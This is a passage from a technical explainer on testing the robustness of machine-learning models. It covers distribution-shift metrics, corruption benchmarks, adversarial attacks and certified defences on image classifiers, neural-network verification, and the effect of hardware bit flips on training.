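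Models are hard to compare on such data because accuracy after a shift reflects both overall quality and robustness, and generally better models tend to do better on every test. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80 percent accuracy on the ordinary test to 75 percent after a shift, and another that falls from 90 to 76. The second is still slightly more accurate after the shift, but it has lost 14 points and the first only 5.

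Taori and colleagues separate the two with a measure they call effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is accuracy after the shift, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with ordinary accuracy x. To find β, researchers plot standard models' shifted accuracy against their ordinary accuracy, using scales that stretch out the values near 0 and 100 percent, and fit a straight line. Suppose the line predicts 68 percent after the shift for a model with 80 percent ordinary accuracy, and 80 percent for one with 90 percent. Then the first model in the example has an effective robustness of +7 points, and the second has −4.

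A method can raise effective robustness while lowering both standard and shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy with the method minus the shifted accuracy without it. On one set of video clips, they scored each network on the worst frame among near-identical neighbours. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but for ResNet-50 models the average relative robustness was −8.5 points, meaning that they were less accurate on these frames than the same models without that training.

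### Do artificial changes predict natural ones?

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most of the techniques that made models more robust to artificial changes did little or nothing on the collected datasets. Training on much more data was the main exception, but its gains were small and uneven. In the best case, the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 points to 7.5, while one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

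Effective robustness to the average image corruption had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, accounting for about 6 percent of the variance. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05.

The low correlation is a reason not to treat an average corruption score as a measure of general robustness. But it doesn't show that artificial fog fails to predict performance in real fog, because ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs gathered in much the same way as the originals, with no deliberate effort to include fog or dirty lenses. Taori and colleagues also found that some corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, tracked the dataset shifts better than others did, but models trained on those corruptions gained no substantial effective robustness on these shifts.

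Many robustness methods use data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) suggest in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that a model's robustness to a corruption depends on how closely these alterations resemble it. Hendrycks and Dietterich had asked researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, but an alteration can look like a corruption without being the same operation. For example, overlaying several slightly shifted copies of a picture produces an effect similar to motion blur.

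To measure this, Mintun and colleagues ran altered images through a network and recorded the average effect of each alteration on the network's last hidden layer. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is

d = min over sampled alterations a of ‖F(a) − average F(c)‖,

where F(a) is the recorded effect of alteration a, and the average runs over random instances of the corruption. They take the minimum because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, error on noisy images stayed low until almost none of the altered training images contained that noise. Across 512 combinations of basic alterations, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions they examined.

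They next wrote 30 new corruptions and picked the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on the new set as on ImageNet-C. The table shows the error rates of ResNet-50 networks trained with different augmentation methods. The last two columns show how many points each method gained over ordinary training.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on new set (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new set |
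|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, was nearly tied with AugMix on ImageNet-C but lost most of its advantage on the new set of corruptions. Methods that use a broad mix of alterations kept more of theirs. Five other networks that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent change between the two sets, so the new corruptions are probably not just harder.

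Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back some dissimilar corruption types for a final test, as with other data. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra types for checking models during development, but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the main 15 for this purpose. The same concern applies to an experiment in *DeepTest*, in which retraining on artificial fog cut a steering network's mean squared error in fog from 0.18 to 0.10. The same program generated the fog in the retraining and test images, so the improvement might not carry over to real fog.

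### When ordinary accuracy is a good guide

Artificial tests predict accuracy under natural shifts poorly, and the ordinary test score may do better. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line. The fit had an R² of 0.98 for the satellite images and at least 0.99 for several alternative test sets for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Training longer or on more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted data, by an amount that could be predicted from the line.

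Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple case. Suppose there are two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. The inputs have d dimensions and form a round Gaussian cloud of width σ about the point μ for one class and −μ for the other. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy

acc = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let a shift scale the centre by α, push it a distance b in a random direction Δ, and scale the width by γ. Substituting the new centre and width gives

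Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + b θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖).

The last term is small when d is large, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed θ. The rest is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every linear classifier. With a slope of 0.7, a model with 90 percent ordinary accuracy falls to about 82 percent, and one with 95 percent falls to about 88 percent.

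The derivation also indicates when the line should stop fitting. The last term need not be small if an adversary picks Δ after seeing θ, or if the model has learned something about the shift from extra training data. The clouds must keep their shape as well. Independent noise in every pixel violates this condition, because neighbouring pixels in real photographs vary together. On CIFAR-10 with such noise, the fit had an R² of 0.44, but when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93.

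The tumour data is a more worrying exception. Models that were 95 percent accurate on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 percent, no better than a coin toss, to 95 percent at the new one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that when data is noisy and has many features irrelevant to the task, the models with the best ordinary accuracy can be the worst after a shift. Noisy data is common outside benchmarks, so a team cannot assume that its problem follows the usual line.

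Drawing the line also requires labelled data from the new conditions. A hospital with one model and no labelled images of its own cannot tell whether its case resembles the satellite images or the tumour data.

### Models with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and other random parts of training. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On the most severe pixelation in ImageNet-C, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation 2.4 points, so two networks with nearly the same ordinary accuracy could easily differ by five points. A network's ordinary score barely predicted its scores on the corruptions, and scores on different corruptions were at most weakly related.

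D'Amour and colleagues call such a training procedure underspecified because many different networks fit the training data and pass the ordinary test equally well, and the procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. When the training data rewards a misleading cue, which is a different and more familiar problem, every retrained network should show the same defect.

This can be consistent with the finding that ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift. Miller and colleagues compared models whose ordinary accuracies differed widely, while the 50 networks differed by only fractions of a point, and a line that predicts large differences well may be useless for small ones. The type of shift also mattered. On ObjectNet, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points, but pairs of networks still gave different answers on 51 percent of the images, compared with about 25 percent on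 ordinary test images from the same classes.

The effect also appeared in models designed for medical use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in retinal images. The versions varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of such images did not easily explain the difference. In a similar experiment with skin conditions, accuracy varied between versions for some skin types, although much of that variation was consistent with chance.

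The results of a stress test therefore apply to the trained model that was tested, and not necessarily to others produced by the same procedure. If a company retrains its model every night on fresh data, last month's scores on corrupted inputs may no longer hold, even if the code and the accuracy on ordinary inputs haven't changed.

### Larger models and reworded instructions

Scale has clearly helped with severe corruptions. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a much larger network that had first trained on 300 million images. Its accuracy under the worst pixelation was 55.5 percent, against 19.7 percent for ResNet-50. But 30 versions of this network that differed only in the last stage of training varied by 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test. Taori and colleagues judged that even a thousand times more training data was far from closing the gap on collected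 data.

Training on other data can also change the line itself. Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 pictures, without further training. These networks lost less accuracy on a new version of the test set than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. Two versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written descriptions, were slightly above the usual line. These results date from 2020 and 2021, and they don't establish how accurate the far larger vision-language models of 2026 are on unfamiliar images.

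Effective robustness is also harder to define for models trained on a large part of the web. It requires an ordinary test set that represents the training data and a shifted one that doesn't, but for these models it may be unclear which of the two the training data resembles more.

For language models, one way around this is to keep the task fixed and change the wording. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure prompt robustness as

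R = min(accuracy on reworded instructions / accuracy on original instructions, 1).

This ratio doesn't show changes that cancel out, and neither does the net count of misread frames in a bit-flip experiment. If rewording makes an agent fail 15 tasks it had completed and complete 15 it had failed, R is still a perfect 1.

Rewording is also a metamorphic relation, and it can be wrong in the same way as the mirrored road. Rabanser and colleagues give "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as equivalent requests. They are equivalent for most customers, but an agent would be wrong to treat them alike for someone who has a mobile phone plan and a separate music subscription from the same company.

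Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose faster. Their overall score combines robustness, consistency across repeated runs, and the agent's ability to predict its own failures. They say consistency and predictability most need work, so the slow overall progress doesn't show that sensitivity to wording has persisted.

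### Uses of artificial tests

Artificial corruptions remain useful because the tester knows exactly what changed. By adding five densities of fog to the same labelled photographs, an engineer can see roughly how much fog makes a sign classifier begin to fail, and use that to propose a limit for the operating envelope. A collected dataset usually mixes changes in lighting, camera, background and subject, so the tester can't tell which change caused a fall in accuracy. Collected data is also expensive because specialists may have to label it, as with a new set of tissue images, whereas a program can blur existing images in minutes and keep their labels. Taori and colleagues warn against reading their results as a reason to stop research on corruptions.

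The main weakness of artificial tests is that they may not match real conditions, which engineers have to check separately for each use. For the delivery vehicle, they could run the artificial fog test first, then photograph real signs in fog near the density at which errors began to rise. If the classifier fails at about the same density in both, the engineers have some reason to trust the artificial fog test for that classifier. The comparison wouldn't justify relying on the suite's artificial snow, and they would have to repeat it after retraining the classifier.

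## What does adversarial testing show that random testing does not?

Testers can sample fog or blur at random, but they have to search for adversarial perturbations, usually using the model's gradients. This search can find failures that random sampling would almost never find. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, which has led researchers to look for proofs of robustness.

### The worst-case problem

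Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack as an optimization problem. Take a model with parameters θ, an input x with correct label y, and a loss L that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The tester looks for

max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S,

where S is the set of changes that the tester allows. Usually S contains every change up to some size ε. There are two common ways to measure size. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

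A model's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly under every change in the set S. Testers can seldom compute it, so they usually report the accuracy that remains after a particular attack, which is always equal to or higher than the robust accuracy.

The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD (which here climbs the loss, despite its name). It computes how the loss depends on each pixel, moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has moved by more than ε. It then repeats these steps from the new point:

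xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₜ, y))),

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixels and Π is the pulling back.

### A toy classifier with 10,000 pixels

Suppose a greyscale picture has 100 × 100 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. A linear classifier computes the score w·x + b from the pixel values x and reports a stop sign if the score is positive. Every weight in w is either +0.01 or −0.01, and one picture of a stop sign has a score of 0.5. The tester allows each pixel to change by ε = 0.01, which is hard to see because it is only about two and a half steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

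The gradient of a linear classifier points the same way for every input. The loss rises when pixels with positive weights get darker and pixels with negative weights get brighter. With α = 0.004, each full step lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 0.4.

| Step | Change to each pixel | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.008 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.012, pulled back to 0.010 | −0.5 |

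The classifier misses the stop sign from the second step on.

Now suppose the tester flips a coin for each pixel to decide whether to add or subtract 0.01. This random perturbation is exactly as large as the searched one by either distance. But each pixel now raises or lowers the score by 0.0001 at random, and these changes mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, so it would have to fall 50 standard deviations below its mean to turn the score negative. The probability of that is below e⁻¹²⁵⁰, so even billions of random perturbations would almost certainly all pass.

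The perturbation found by search reaches the decision boundary when it moves each pixel by 0.005. Perturbations that set each pixel's direction by coin flip must move each pixel by 0.5, half the brightness range, before 16 percent of them cross the boundary. The ratio is 100, the square root of the number of pixels. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that this square-root rule also holds for nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary is not too curved. In an example in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs tolerated random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation.

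An attacker can also fool the toy classifier without choosing every pixel freely. If the attacker can only mix 100 randomly chosen patterns, the shortest mixture that fools it is about ten times as long as the shortest unrestricted perturbation, but still only a tenth as long as a random perturbation would need to be.

In a real network the gradient changes from point to point, and the search can stop at a local maximum that is not the worst input. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around the same picture. The searches ended far apart, but their final losses were very similar. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist.

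Developers can also use the search for damaging perturbations to train a network. In adversarial training, they find a damaging perturbation of each training picture and train the network on the perturbed version. A network trained this way on CIFAR-10 was 46 percent accurate against the strongest attacks tested.

### When an attack finds nothing

If a search finds no failures, the model may be robust or the search may be poor. Suppose a developer tries to defend the toy classifier by rounding each pixel to the nearest of 256 brightness levels. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero, PGD never leaves its starting point, and the test finds no failures. Yet the perturbation from the table still works. A shift of 0.01 is 2.55 levels, which rounds to three, and the score falls to −0.68, lower than without the defence. The tester can find this perturbation just by ignoring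 the rounding when computing gradients, since a rounded picture is nearly the same as the original.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed robustness to attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that were missing, randomized or numerically useless. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Five of the seven, tested without adversarial training, kept 5 percent accuracy or less under attack. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not hide gradients, kept 47 percent on CIFAR-10.

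Athalye and colleagues list checks for whether an attack is failing for the wrong reason. A one-step attack should not beat one that takes many steps. An attack without access to the gradients should not beat one with access. If the attacker may change the picture without limit, every attack should succeed, because the attacker could replace the picture. A larger ε should produce more model failures. And if random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none, the gradient search is broken. Random testing is therefore a useful check on adversarial testing, though a poor substitute for it.

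By 2020 most developers of defences knew that they should test each defence with attacks adapted to it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to do this. They found no single strategy that worked against all thirteen and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A defence fails if even one attack succeeds, so its developers have to show that none can.

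Recent evaluations of language models have also found that defences which held against a fixed set of attacks often failed once testers adapted the attacks to them.

Automated attacks are still useful as a minimum standard. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD with two other attacks and has no settings for the tester to choose. It counts a picture as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds. Combining attacks helps because two that are equally strong on average may break different pictures. If each breaks 40 out of 100 pictures and 25 of those are the same, together they break 55, so robust accuracy is at most 45 percent rather than 60.

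*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of a set of robust ImageNet models on 1,000 pictures. One model had 48.4 percent accuracy after 100 steps of PGD but 42.4 percent under AutoAttack, and another had 52.1 percent under PGD and 49.6 percent under AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, screens models for signs of hidden gradients, such as a large discrepancy between attacks with and without access to the model's internals.

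### Current standings

The main public ranking, RobustBench, uses AutoAttack to compare image classifiers. Its maintainers knew that developers might tailor defences to AutoAttack, and the paper *RobustBench* invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack seems to overestimate robustness.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in the ranking, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary models. The CIFAR-10 model most robust to ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 (eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale) labels 93.6 percent of clean pictures correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary model. Under attack, the robust model's accuracy falls to 75.28 percent, even though people barely notice the changes.

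| Pictures and allowed change | Models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

The last column compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same design, and covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found an exact match. The matched models may have been trained on different data, so the column is a rough measure of how much adversarial training reduces performance.

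All these figures are upper bounds, and each applies to one kind of distance. Athalye and colleagues note that a network trained only against ℓ∞ changes gains limited protection against other kinds of change.

### Proving that no perturbation works

A certificate avoids the uncertainty about attacks by proving that no perturbation in S changes the model's answer. (Regulators use a similar word for something else. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, define certification as a third party's written assurance that a product meets its requirements.)

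An ℓ∞ change of size ε can lower the toy classifier's score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 100ε. The score starts at 0.5, so no change smaller than 0.005 can make it negative. A proof is harder for most neural networks because they contain many units that output max(0, z). If we knew which units were on (z > 0) and which were off, the network would be linear and the proof would be just as easy. But if n units could be either on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations.

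Relaxed methods avoid the combinations by computing bounds. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). Its output is 1.5 − a − b, and the tester wants to prove that this is always positive. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest lower bound on the output is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove it. The bound is too pessimistic because a and b can't both be 1. An exact method would split the problem into two cases. If x ≥ 0, then b is 0, and if x ≤ 0, then a is 0. The output is at least 0.5 in both cases, so it is always positive.

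A relaxed method may therefore fail to verify a robust network, but it never verifies one that isn't robust. An exact method always reaches the right answer given enough time. The best current tools combine the two, computing quick bounds and splitting the problem only where those bounds are too loose.

### How far verification has scaled

In 2019, exact methods could handle networks with up to about 100,000 units, and only if developers had trained them in ways that limited what they could learn. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools tested on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The second-placed tool solved 3,108, and its two developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.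 The 2026 competition had 24 main benchmarks, up from 16 in 2025, when 8 teams took part (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

A success rate of 94 percent does not mean that 94 percent of networks in use are verifiable, because contestants proposed many of the problems and voted on which to include. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, accounts for only 18 of the problems. Size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, which also depends on the number of inputs, the allowed change and how the network was trained. In one benchmark of indoor photographs, the allowed change is a camera movement of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

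Ladner and colleagues report two figures for each of six networks trained specifically for verification: accuracy on clean pictures and certified accuracy, the share of pictures that the network labels correctly with a proof that no allowed change alters the answer. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, one network had 57.2 percent clean accuracy and 35.5 percent certified accuracy. The leading adversarially trained model has 93.6 percent clean accuracy and 75.3 percent accuracy at the same distance, but the second figure covers only attacks that people have tried. Choosing the first network in order to have proof means giving up more than a third of the second model's clean accuracy.

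Some of the gap comes from the verifier rather than the network. At the smaller distance of 2/255, a wide network had 60.3 percent certified accuracy and a narrower one had 66.0 percent. But the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per picture on 14.3 percent of pictures for the wide network and 6.6 percent for the narrower one. If all the unfinished cases were robust, the wide network would have 74.6 percent and the narrower one 72.6 percent, so it is unclear which network is more robust.

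Verifiers can also be wrong, since they are programs and can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the winner gave one incorrect or unsupported answer, another tool gave 94, and a third gave 955, largely because of a late bug. To catch such errors, the organizers include problems with known answers, such as logic puzzles encoded as networks, and others with hidden counterexamples, just as bugs are planted to judge testers. Many proofs also treat the network's calculations as exact, but the computer rounds them, so the verdict on a borderline input can depend on the software that runs the network.

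### Randomized smoothing

Networks large enough for full-size photographs need another approach. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and construct a second one, g. To label a picture, g adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs f on many noisy copies, and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose f gives the most frequent answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every picture within an ℓ2 distance of

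R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. On a picture with 10,000 pixels, an attacker could reach this distance by changing one pixel by 64 percent of the brightness range, or every pixel by 0.64 percent.

The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noise. Moving a picture by δ moves its cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the frequencies of f's answers can't change much. With two classes, the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the probability of the original answer falls to

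Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, this drops from 0.9 to 0.5 when δ has length 0.64, beyond which g may change its answer. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

The toy classifier shows why random noise works here even though it failed badly as a test. The classifier's boundary is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from the picture of the stop sign. With σ = 0.5, the noise leaves the answer unchanged 84 percent of the time, and the formula gives R = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the exact distance to the boundary. The noise has a typical length of 50, a hundred times the radius it certifies. Random perturbations of the attacker's size almost never cross the boundary, but much larger ones cross it often enough to reveal how near it is. For a neural network, the guarantee applies only to g, because the boundary of f could have any shape inside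 the cloud of noisy pictures.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph and left at most a 0.1 percent chance that the stated radius was too large. Labelling a picture without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but g returned no label 12 percent of the time because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1 percent.

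More noise increases the certified radius but lowers accuracy. At a radius of 0.5, the best smoothed ImageNet classifier had 49 percent certified accuracy and 67 percent accuracy on clean images. At a radius of 3, the best had 12 percent certified accuracy and 44 percent clean accuracy. The base network was a ResNet-50, which ordinarily classifies about 76 percent of clean images correctly.

### What a local certificate covers

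The certificate applies to one input and one distance. It also concerns stability rather than correctness. If g mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit and p_A is 0.9, the wrong answer gets the same radius of 0.64 as a right one would. Certified accuracy takes correctness into account by using labels, but it is an average over a test set, and it can fall when the inputs change. A vehicle could compute a new certificate for each frame without knowing the label, if it had the time, and would then know only that its answer was stable. (Certificates over whole distributions of inputs are a separate subject.)

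*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that ordinary Gaussian smoothing also limits the shape of the protected region to a round ℓ2 ball, and that researchers have tried other kinds of noise to protect regions of other shapes.

### Do tiny perturbations matter in use?

An engineer may object that adversarial testing puts effort into events that hardly ever happen, since rain and other natural conditions don't use a model's gradients to find changes that make it fail. In the toy example, random noise of the attacker's size causes a failure with probability below e⁻¹²⁵⁰, so without an attacker the failure adds practically nothing to the failure rate. The changes that do occur are also far larger than the certificate covers. Fog that brightens each of 10,000 pixels by 0.1 has an ℓ2 length of 10, more than 15 times the certified radius of 0.64.

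The objection is largely right for a system that nobody has a reason to attack, because failures count towards a failure rate only as often as they occur in use. Adversarial robustness is also not a good stand-in for general robustness, because Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation between it and robustness on newly collected photographs.

When there is an attacker, though, how often an input occurs under random noise doesn't matter, because the attacker will keep using whatever works. Someone who designs a sticker to make a system misread a stop sign needs to find only one design that works, and can then print it many times.

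The tools can also handle larger changes. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a generative network to produce sheared versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier has to prove that a classifier reads every version within a given range correctly. The guarantee covers only the digits that the generator can produce, which may not include every sheared digit that people write. Another benchmark, for controllers with two to six inputs, requires proof that a safety property holds throughout the bounded set of states in which the system operates. Such a proof covers rare and common inputs alike, and the objection about tiny perturbations doesn't apply. Comparable proofs aren't possible for camera images because they have too many pixels.

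The usual certificates also don't cover the sticker on the delivery vehicle's stop sign. If the sticker changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each, the change has an ℓ2 length of 5, about eight times the certified radius, and it also exceeds any small ℓ∞ limit. To test for stickers, engineers would need a different set S, such as every pattern that fits in a sticker-sized patch on the sign, and would have to search it at the distances and angles from which the vehicle will see the sign.

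## What do hardware and computation errors do to a model?

A sign classifier can misread a clear, unaltered photograph if the computer running it miscalculates. Radiation can cause a transient fault, which flips a bit once but leaves the circuit intact. A manufacturing defect or wear can cause a permanent fault, which leaves part of a circuit stuck at 0 or 1. Defects and wear can also cause an intermittent fault by slowing a signal so that the circuit miscalculates only at certain temperatures or voltages. Engineers call it silent data corruption when a fault produces a wrong value without an error signal.

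Such events are rare on any one chip, but developers train large language models on thousands of GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic) for weeks or months. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would average one incident about every eight days.

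### One flipped bit in the number 0.5

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number e, and 23 fraction bits that encode a fraction f between 0 and 1. For ordinary values,

value = (−1)ˢ × (1 + f) × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷.

For 0.5, s and f are 0 and e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips, e becomes 254 and the value becomes 2¹²⁷.

| Bit that flips | New value |
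|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Last exponent bit | 1.0 |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | about 0.50000006, a change of 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for flips in the exponent bits, numbered from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest). Flipping bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2 to the power 2ʲ, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor, as long as the value stays finite. For the top bit, the factor is 2¹²⁸. That bit is 0 in every number with magnitude below 2, which includes most of the weights and gradients in a typical network, so flipping it usually makes the number enormous.

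Developers often train language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits but only seven fraction bits. In this format, flipping the last fraction bit of 0.5 changes the value by about 0.004, while flipping the top exponent bit does the same damage as in float32.

### Where injectors introduce the error

*TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) injects faults into a model's individual operations. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, represents a program as a graph of operations such as additions and matrix multiplications, and it doesn't allow changes to a finished graph. TensorFI therefore copies the whole graph and replaces each operation with one that computes the same result but can corrupt it on request. The tester can set an output to zero, replace it with random values, or flip a bit in one or all of its numbers, and then compare the final answer with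 that of a fault-free run. TensorFI simulates only transient faults that corrupt an operation's output while a trained model is in use, so it doesn't cover a flipped bit in a stored weight, as in the delivery vehicle.

Tools built on NVBit, which inserts extra code into programs running on NVIDIA GPUs, can inject errors at single instructions. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flip chosen bits in an input just before a matrix-multiply instruction and restore them just after it. The error then spreads through the rest of the calculation as a real one would, and the program still runs fast enough to train a model.

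The most detailed injectors simulate the chip's logic gates and hold one connection at 0 or 1. Tung, Huang and colleagues did this for a cut-down version of a data-centre GPU in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). They ran 63 small test programs, which took more than three million simulator-hours, so nobody could simulate the training of a language model this way.

### Why most faults do little

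Many faults never become active. For one test program, Tung and colleagues found that the inputs could exercise only 1,507 of 6,925 candidate fault sites. Other faults cause errors that the hardware either corrects or detects and reports.

Many of the wrong values that get through are too close to the right ones to matter. If a classifier gives "stop sign" a score of 3.1 and the next-highest label 1.2, an error of 0.004 in either score can't change the answer. A unit that outputs max(0, z) also removes any error in a negative z that stays negative. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped each bit position in turn while training a small language model, and only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect.

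A value near 10³⁸ makes every other term in a sum negligible. The next multiplication may overflow to infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"). Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one bad value can turn a whole layer's output into NaN.

Each training step computes predictions in a forward pass, computes gradients in a backward pass, and then updates the weights. Many developers clip gradients, which gives training some protection against errors. If the overall size of the gradients ‖G‖ exceeds a limit τ, they multiply every gradient by τ/‖G‖. Suppose the limit is 1 and one corrupted gradient reaches 10¹⁰. Clipping keeps the update small, but it also shrinks all the correct gradients by a factor of 10¹⁰, so the model learns practically nothing from that batch. In a job that averages gradients across thousands of GPUs, one faulty chip could waste a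 step for all of them. Altenbernd and colleagues point out this risk but tested only a single GPU.

### Single-bit flips are a minority

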